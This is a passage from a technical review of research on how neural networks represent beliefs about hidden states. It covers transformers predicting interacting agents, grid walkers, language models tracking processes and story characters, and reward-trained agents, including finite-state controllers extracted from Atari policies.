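The edits closed about 98% of the gap between the original prediction and the intended one. Many of these combinations of beliefs could never arise in a real exchange, so the network can't have memorised the right output for each pair. Partial edits, which blended the old and new beliefs, produced correspondingly intermediate predictions.

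Step 1 was crucial. Changing the activations along the probes' directions was less reliable, because probes sometimes detect weak copies of the belief that have little effect on the output. A high probe score therefore doesn't show where to intervene.

The edits also failed in some loops. When one partner was a two-state source whose observer has to count symbols since the last reset, as in the Simple Nonunifilar Channel, the edits closed between 69% and 90% of the gap in three cases. In the fourth, the prediction ended up 41% farther from the target than without the edit. In that case, an edit adjusted so that it couldn't disturb the other agent's representation closed only 14% of the gap. Ehrlich and colleagues don't know why these loops are different.

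The edits were made to the last layer, so only a normalisation and the final readout came after them. The results show that the network's output depends on a separate representation of each agent, but not that the network uses those representations to update its beliefs as new symbols arrive.

### More agents, and hidden actions

To test the predicted savings, Ehrlich and colleagues arranged two to five Mess3 agents in a ring, where each agent's output is the next agent's input. Each agent has three memory states and three possible pending symbols, which makes nine combined states, so a belief about it takes 8 numbers because the probabilities sum to 1. For N agents, separate beliefs take 8N numbers and a joint belief takes 9ᴺ − 1.

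These are upper limits, since most of the variation may lie in far fewer dimensions. The researchers therefore also counted how many dimensions account for 95% of the variation in an ideal observer's joint belief.

| Agents | Separate beliefs, upper limit | Joint belief, upper limit | Joint belief, 95% of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 728 | 19 |
| 4 | 32 | 6,560 | 52 |
| 5 | 40 | 59,048 | 124 |

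In all three cases, the number of dimensions the trained networks used was within one of the number needed for separate beliefs. The joint belief would have needed 2.5 to 11 times as many. With five agents, the joint belief could not have fit, since it needs 124 dimensions and the residual stream has only 120. With three agents, it needs only 19 and would have fit easily. Halving or doubling the width of the residual stream hardly changed the number of dimensions the three-agent networks used.

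The savings depend on seeing what every agent does. Suppose U sends a bit from its memory, and T either copies or reverses it. If we see U send 1 and T reply 0, we know that U's bit is 1 and that T reverses. If we see only the reply of 0, either U's bit is 0 and T copies, or U's bit is 1 and T reverses. Each possibility for U and each possibility for T has probability 1/2, but the two are now linked, and separate beliefs about U and T would lose that link.

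Ehrlich and colleagues tested this with pairs of five-state agents. For an ideal observer who sees both agents' symbols, 8 dimensions account for 95% of the variation in the belief. Hiding either agent's symbols raises the number to about 22. An observer who sees less therefore needs a larger representation to make the best possible predictions of the symbols they do see.

Three networks were trained on each of five random pairs of agents. One network received everything, and the other two each received only one agent's symbols. The networks that received everything needed an average of 16 dimensions to account for 95% of the variation, while the others needed about 27. The networks with less information needed more dimensions in all ten comparisons, but the difference ranged from 2 to 21 and disappeared when the threshold was lowered to 80%. Even the networks that received everything used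 twice as many dimensions as the ideal observer, so the count includes much besides beliefs. The direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but its size isn't a reliable measure of what the networks represent about the agents.

### A walker's position and its destination

Brenner, Knösche and Scherf (2026), in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, trained a network on behaviour that looks more purposeful. A walker takes 20 steps on a grid and has to finish at a given point, and all routes that do so are equally likely. For instance, a walker four cells east of its endpoint with 14 steps left goes west with probability 0.41 and east with probability 0.13. The network is given only the first few moves and predicts the next one.

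To predict the rest of the route, an observer needs only the walker's position and the time. The transformers calculated both in their first attention layer by averaging the moves so far. This gives the walker's displacement divided by the number of steps, along with a signal for the time. These quantities accounted for 86% to 99% of the variation in the activations at that stage.

In one version, the walker was heading for one of two endpoints, and the network had to infer which. Another version had obstacles. Networks trained on different versions had very similar activations after the attention layer, but much less similar ones after the next layer. The networks first computed the walker's position, which is the same problem in every version, and then used the destination and the obstacles to predict its next move. Even with two possible destinations, the position and the time determine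 the odds of each, so the network doesn't need a separate memory of the walker's destination.

Good prediction doesn't require this division into stages. Brenner and colleagues also trained 60 recurrent networks, which read the moves one at a time. These networks predicted just as well. Probes could recover the position and the time from them, but both were mixed with other information rather than held in a separate stage.

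In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), a six-layer transformer learned to predict agents that pursued a series of subgoals in a grid world. The training data didn't label the subgoals, but linear probes could identify the current one from activations deep in the network. For a predictor, a subgoal is another hidden state that affects what comes next. The finding is consistent with the result that many goals can fit the same behaviour, because the experimenters fitted the probes using the true subgoals. The probes could therefore identify the current subgoal from a known list, but couldn't establish that the list was correct.

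### Tests on pretrained language models

The networks so far were small and were trained on the processes in question. A language model learns from text by many authors. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that such a model has to infer what an author believes and wants in order to continue a text. For example, to plausibly continue a text that starts to give evidence that rutabagas are sentient, the model needs some idea of what else a person with that opinion would believe, but it isn't committed to those beliefs itself.

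In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested for belief states in six open language models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each language model 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov model, with no explanation or further training. They used 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed so that the language models were unlikely to have seen them. The language model had to work out both the rules of the process generating the letters and its current hidden state.

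Near the end of the sequences, linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. In two of the four families of processes, the activations contained more information about the belief than the next-letter probabilities could explain. When Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief at the last ten positions, the model's predictions shifted towards those that fit the new belief. The replacement worked best in the last third of the layers. In many models, later layers undid changes made in earlier ones.

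There are reasons for caution here too. In three of the four families, probes could recover much of a belief even from activations produced by letters without any long-range pattern. For some processes, the probes did no better on the real sequences. The processes were also chosen to be fairly predictable. Each had a single source, so the experiment didn't test whether a language model keeps separate beliefs about several agents.

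The true hidden states behind ordinary text are unknown, so Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that together form a triangle or a similar shape, as beliefs about a few states would. In 5 of the 13 candidate groups, a mixture of the features predicted the next word better than any single feature did. Only one of these five, which seems to distinguish first, second and third person, also did well when Levinson used it to steer the model's output. It scored 0.42, but a random group of features reached 0.36, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

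The tests closest to the case of several agents use characters in stories. Zhu and colleagues (2024) decoded both a protagonist's beliefs and an all-knowing observer's from a language model's activations. Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model answers a question about what a character believes. The model attaches internal tags to the characters and to the states of objects, and uses them to look back to the right place in the text. If the story says that one character can see another, a further tag lets the model update its representation of what the first character believes.

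A character's belief is different from the beliefs in the feedback loops. A character may believe that a cup contains tea when the reader knows it contains coffee. In the loops, the observer has beliefs about an agent's memory, and the agent may have no beliefs at all. The lookup mechanism also doesn't show that a language model calculates probabilities for each character. Ehrlich and colleagues say the pivotal next step is to find out whether pretrained models use separate beliefs for interacting agents, which requires a method that doesn't need the correct beliefs in advance.

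### Whether the agents are there

Any joint process can be written as a loop of two transducers, so finding two transducers in a record doesn't show that two agents produced it. For example, the golden mean process has only one source, but two devices connected in a loop can also produce it. The first device emits a 1 if it receives a 0, and tosses a coin to choose its next symbol if it receives a 1. The second sends every symbol straight back. Neither device has any memory, because the symbol passing between them carries all the information.

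A split that makes the beliefs much smaller is useful for prediction, and Ehrlich and colleagues suggest judging splits by the complexity of their parts. But a large reduction doesn't show that the parts are agents. Separate beliefs reduced 242 dimensions to 10 for five random sources that took no input and pursued no goals. A thermometer and a rain gauge on different continents would also be easier to track separately.

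The probes can't identify the split either, because researchers have to choose one before they can calculate the beliefs to look for. A process may have several compact splits, and Ehrlich and colleagues leave open which of them a transformer would tend to represent. Success with a known pair of agents shows that a network can represent them separately, but it doesn't yet give us a way to discover how many agents an unfamiliar record contains, or where one ends and another begins.

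The networks in these experiments predict the next symbols of both agents but choose nothing. Training rewards only accurate predictions, regardless of what the symbols lead to. We could replace U with such a network by drawing U's symbols from its predictions and sending them to a real T. If its predictions were good, the network would behave like U, but any purpose in that behaviour would come from whoever designed U.

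## Networks trained to act

A network that learns from reward isn't scored on the accuracy of its predictions. It only has to remember what helps it choose actions, which can be much less than a predictor needs, as in the tiger problem. It may therefore not contain the belief states that researchers have found in next-symbol predictors. Most studies of reward-trained networks look for beliefs about the environment, and a few look for the states of the agent's own policy.

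### Beliefs in recurrent agents

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared recurrent networks with ideal Bayesian agents. They trained the networks by *meta-learning*, in which every episode presents a new task from the same family, so the network has to work out within the episode which task it faces. Each episode lasted 20 steps. In ten of the 14 task families, the networks only made predictions. The other four were slot machines with two arms, where the networks learned from reward.

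In one of these tasks, the agent chooses between two arms. Each pays 1 or 0 with a fixed probability of paying 1, which is equally likely at the start to be any value from 0 to 1. An ideal agent has to remember only four numbers, the wins and losses on each arm. For example, if an arm has paid three times in four pulls, its expected payoff is 2/3. The ideal agent sometimes pulls the arm with the lower expected payoff, because it knows less about that arm and may discover that it is better. The trained networks earned almost exactly as much as the ideal agent.

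Mikulik and colleagues then tested whether the two agents also had equivalent memories. They gave both the same sequence of actions and rewards, fitted a function that translates one memory into the other, and checked whether the translated memory led to equally good choices. It did when they translated the network's memory into the ideal agent's four numbers, but the match was often worse in the other direction. They suspect the network keeps distinctions that the ideal agent drops. In a coin-prediction task, for instance, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave the network in different states.

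Only the translation into the network's memory intervenes on the trained network, and it gave the weaker result. It also set the rest of the memory to its average value, which may have disturbed the output. The translation out of the network shows only a correlation between its memory and the correct belief about the arms. Even this correlation should be interpreted cautiously, because the memories of untrained networks often matched about as well. A large random network tends to retain some information about its whole history, from which a flexible enough function can recover the counts.

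How closely a trained network resembles an ideal Bayesian agent also depends on the training objective. An agent that maximises expected reward is indifferent to risk. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) changed the meta-training to produce agents that respond to risk, or that act differently when they detect gaps in their knowledge.

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) measured how many bits of information a network's memory carries about the correct belief. They trained five types of recurrent network to estimate the *Q-function*, which gives the total future reward an agent can expect after each action.

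In one task, an agent walks down a corridor to a crossroads, where a treasure lies either up or down. The agent learns the treasure's location at the start and has to remember it. With a corridor of length 50, there are 102 combinations of position and treasure location, so the belief contains at most log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. Across networks and stages of training, the correlation between information and reward was 0.82. In the other tasks, it was between 0.53 and 0.60.

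If the agent can see when it reaches the crossroads, it needs only one of the 5 bits to act well, the one that gives the treasure's location. Most of the rest concerns the agent's position, which the network has to track because the Q-function depends on it. With the discount factor of 0.98, the treasure's 4 points are worth about 1.5 at the start of the corridor and the full 4 at the crossroads. Lambrechts and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the Q-function generally takes more information than choosing the best action.

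The experiments also included variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. The agent received noisy readings of them, so a network trained to predict its observations would have had to track them. In the reward-trained networks, information about these variables fell during training, while information about the useful ones rose. Some irrelevant information remained, and with four irrelevant variables in the corridor task, the memory still held more bits about them than about the maze.

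All of these results are correlations with beliefs about the environment. Lambrechts and colleagues didn't alter the networks' memories, so they can't show that the networks used the information measured there.

### Extracting a finite controller

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, studied the agent's own policy. They turned a trained recurrent network into a finite machine in four steps:

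1. Record the network's memory and its internal description of each image while it plays.
2. Train two further networks to compress these into short codes, whose entries can only be −1, 0 or 1, and to reconstruct the originals from the codes.
3. Insert the compressors into the original network, so that everything it remembers or sees has to pass through the codes. If it now plays worse, retrain it to match the original's action probabilities.
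4. List the codes and transitions that occur during play, and merge the states that behave alike.

The result is a *Moore machine*, in which each state has one action and each observation determines the next state. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) points out that the method also works for networks that learned by imitation. Koul and colleagues tested it on such networks in three small tasks with known machines, and recovered the exact machine in 11 of 12 attempts.

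They then applied it to networks that had learned six Atari games from reward. The ranges below cover four choices of code length.

| Game | Original score | Score with codes | States before merging | States after merging | Kinds of observation after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
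| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

The smallest Pong machine has one state for each of the three actions, and each observation leads to the same state whatever came before, so the policy uses no memory. Its epsilon-transducer would have only one state, because a transducer's action can depend directly on the latest observation. In Bowling, the machine's actions don't depend on the screen. It plays a fixed list of actions and then repeats a loop. Koul and colleagues say this would be hard to notice by watching the game. The Freeway machine always moves up.

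This test gives stronger evidence than a correlation, because the network has to keep playing with only the coded memory. In Bowling and Freeway it did so without retraining. In Breakout and Space Invaders, it scored well below the original network even after retraining, so the extracted machine describes a worse player. In Breakout, for example, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. This situation was rare in the data, and the coded network never pressed the button.

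The extracted machines closely resemble the policy's epsilon-transducer, but they contain only transitions that occurred during play. The missing transitions can often be filled in several ways, so there may be more than one smallest machine. Even a machine with a perfect score may not copy the policy faithfully. The Bowling machines both score 60, but they have either 24 or 33 states, depending on the code length, so they probably play different sequences of actions.

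### Supplying a state from outside

Researchers can also choose the state themselves and train a policy to act on it. In *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*, Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network to predict the next observation and reward for a given action. They then used its memory as the input to a policy that learned from reward. Their formal definition of causal states compares joint futures of actions and observations, so it describes the joint process, but the network learns to predict only the environment.

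In one test, an agent in a grid had to fetch a key and go through a door, but it couldn't see whether it had the key. It lost 0.1 points per step and gained 0.5 for the key and 1 for the door. In two layouts, policies that used the predictive memory scored 0.5 and 0.3, the best possible. Recurrent networks that learned from reward alone scored −9.75 and −5.63.

Zhang and colleagues also grouped the memory into a small number of discrete states and graphed the transitions between them. A standard shortest-path algorithm found the best route in both layouts. A policy that learned from reward on the same states averaged −0.17 in the second layout. The states therefore contained enough information to find the best route, but the learner often failed to use it.

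The advantage was less clear in ten Atari games where each frame had a 50% chance of being blank. In eight of them, the predictive memory gave a higher average score than a recurrent network trained on reward, but the 95% confidence intervals were clearly separate only in Centipede. These experiments show that a predictive state of the environment can help an agent learn, but not that reward training alone would produce one.

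*Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Gupta, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) studies which form of belief is most useful to a policy. Robots often represent a belief as a set of *particles*, which are weighted guesses about the hidden state. An *encoder* turns this set into a fixed-length list of numbers for the policy. The paper compares nine encoders on eight tasks, using the same particles and learning algorithm each time. The encoders range from the mean and covariance of the particles to neural networks designed for unordered sets.

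A mean and covariance can leave out information an agent needs. In one task, a simulated ant looks for a target that hides in one of two dens. The dens can be arranged in two ways that have the same mean and covariance, and entering a den from the wrong arrangement ends the game. Agents that saw only these statistics caught the target 29% of the time, compared with 70% to 75% for agents using the other encoders.

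The neural encoders could learn from the policy's reward alone, or Gupta and colleagues could first train them to reconstruct the whole belief or predict a task-relevant label, and then freeze them. The success rates below are for the Set Transformer, an encoder that uses attention to compare particles.

| Task | Reward only | Trained first to reconstruct the belief | Trained first on a task label |
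|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a moving target | 87% | 79% | 87% |
| Catch a target that is usually out of sight | 43% | 40% | 36% |
| Name a hidden number from 1 to 50 | 22% | 62% | 87% |
| Visit five radio beacons (share visited) | 21% | 87% | 100% |
| Go to the beacon that transmits least often | 12% | 13% | 88% |
| Go to the beacon with the most scattered signals | 11% | 13% | 91% |

The encoder trained to reconstruct the belief provides enough information to visit most of the beacons but almost no help in choosing the right one. The beacon that transmits least often has 6 to 15 of the 100 particles, and every other beacon has at least five more than that one. An error of a few particles hardly affects the reconstruction but can change which beacon seems to transmit least often. Gupta and colleagues conclude that an encoding can preserve a belief accurately and still be of little use to a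 policy.

For the beacon tasks, the high scores in the last column relied on a label that an agent in the field wouldn't have, the position of the correct beacon relative to the agent. Training to predict a label can also remove information the agent needs. When the target was usually out of sight, another encoder, Deep Sets, succeeded 59% of the time with reward-only training, 38% after reconstruction training and 30% after training to predict the target's position. An agent that has to search needs to know where else the target might be, and a single best guess leaves this out.

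Gupta and colleagues changed only the encoder and its training, so they can attribute the differences in success to those changes. But the belief about the environment came from particles outside the policy network, and they did not examine what the network did with it.

*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) reports a smaller pilot that gave the policy an explicit measure of uncertainty. In the pilot's game, an agent receives noisy readings of a hidden label, either −1 or +1. It can lose 0.05 points to wait for another reading, or guess the label and gain or lose 1 point. The noise level is also hidden and changes between episodes.

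A policy with a running estimate and a running uncertainty scored 0.919 points on average, and one with an ordinary recurrent summary scored 0.924. With more noise than in training, the first scored 0.650 and the second 0.643. Xiao describes the result with more noise as an advantage for explicit uncertainty, but there were only three runs, and both differences are smaller than the reported spread. Training the memory to match the correct belief lowered the score under heavy noise to 0.634. These results compare ways to represent the environment on one toy task and don't establish that any of them is better.

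### How a simple memory can hold a belief

Many successful agents use *linear* recurrent memory, which multiplies the old memory by a matrix and adds a term that depends on the new input. Bayes' rule isn't linear, so it is not obvious why this works. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear memory can be exact if the environment moves predictably.

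Suppose each action takes every hidden state to one definite new state, and never takes two states to the same one. The belief update then only rearranges the probabilities and multiplies each by the likelihood of the observation. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

w′ = P w + log-likelihoods of the observation.

Here w contains the logarithms of the belief, up to a shared constant, and the matrix P rearranges them. In the tiger problem, listening doesn't move the tiger, so P leaves the entries in place. Each report adds log(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73 to the difference between the two entries, in favour of the door it indicates. This difference is 1.73 times the lead, so a linear memory can track the lead exactly.

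If the environment sometimes moves unpredictably, several old states can lead to the same new one. Their probabilities have to be added before taking the logarithm, which a linear memory can't do. Zhao and colleagues therefore let old evidence fade by a fraction δ at each step:

w′ = (1 − δ) P w + δ × log-likelihoods of the observation.

If unpredictable moves happen with a small frequency proportional to ε, then for a suitable δ, the long-run chance of picking the wrong hidden state shrinks at least as fast as ε log(1/ε), up to a constant factor. Exact Bayesian updating has the same rate. The result doesn't cover highly random environments, but remembering the distant past often helps little there.

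They tested these memories on an agent that moves around a ring of twelve positions and sees which of four beacons seems strongest. It overshoots 5% of the time and slips 5% of the time. Agents that received the exact belief did best. The logarithms from the exact update contain the same information, but they keep drifting downwards, so agents that received them learned slowly and unreliably. The fading memory stays within bounds, and agents learned quickly from it. This agrees with Gupta and colleagues' finding that the form of a belief matters as well as its content.

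Zhao and colleagues built these memories from the known rules of the environment. Networks that had to learn a linear memory from reward also did fairly well, but the researchers didn't look for beliefs inside them. The theorem shows that a linear memory can track the environment, but it doesn't show that training will produce such a memory.

### Comparing a policy's causal states with its activations

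None of these studies computed the epsilon-transducer of a reward-trained policy and compared it with the network's activations, and none recovered a goal from such a transducer. They also didn't look for belief geometry in transformers or language-model agents trained with reward.

In the work on slot machines, Mikulik and colleagues came close to comparing the networks' memories with the causal states of the policy, but they used beliefs about the arms, which aren't necessarily the same. Before the last pull, for example, two different sets of counts can lead to the same choice, so the policy no longer needs to distinguish them. Koul and colleagues extracted states of the policy, but they did so by modifying the network and didn't compare the states with an independently calculated epsilon-transducer.

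*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* suggests extending the search for beliefs in transformers to states of the agent channel and the joint process. To find the agent channel's causal states, one could feed the network the same further observations after different histories and group the histories that lead to the same action probabilities. One could then look for these states in the activations, replace one state with another, and check whether the network's later actions change as predicted.

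Researchers don't design a trained policy as they design the source for a predictor, so they have to discover its causal states from the network itself, with no known states to check against. Knowing the best policy only partly solves this problem, because there may be several. Mikulik and colleagues therefore had to compare rewards on the slot machines rather than action probabilities.

The number of possible inputs is also enormous. The Atari networks received images of 80 by 80 pixels, and even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2⁶⁴⁰⁰ possible images. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a language model has 2.5 billion possible two-token continuations. Learned codes make the problem manageable, but they can leave out a rare observation that matters, as happened with Breakout. The network's action probabilities also vary continuously, so the researcher has to decide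 which differences are small enough to ignore.

A third difficulty is that a network's behaviour and memory change. Lambrechts and colleagues found that their networks' memories kept changing long after the policy had become optimal, so a map of one version's activations may not fit a later version. A slot-machine player also learns during each episode, so its statistical complexity is undefined, as it is for the agent that counts heads and tails.

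An epsilon-transducer has to include responses to observations that the environment may never produce. Before merging, one of the Pong machines had 380 states and 374 kinds of observation, or 142,120 possible combinations of the two. The researchers made their networks sometimes act randomly to collect more varied data, but random actions can't produce a screen that the game never shows. One could feed such screens to the network directly, but reward never shaped its responses to them, so those responses could separate two causal states through an accident of training.

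Solving all of these problems would still not reveal the agent's goal. The Freeway machine is as simple as the robot that always turns right, and it is equally consistent with an agent that only likes moving up and one that wants to cross the road.
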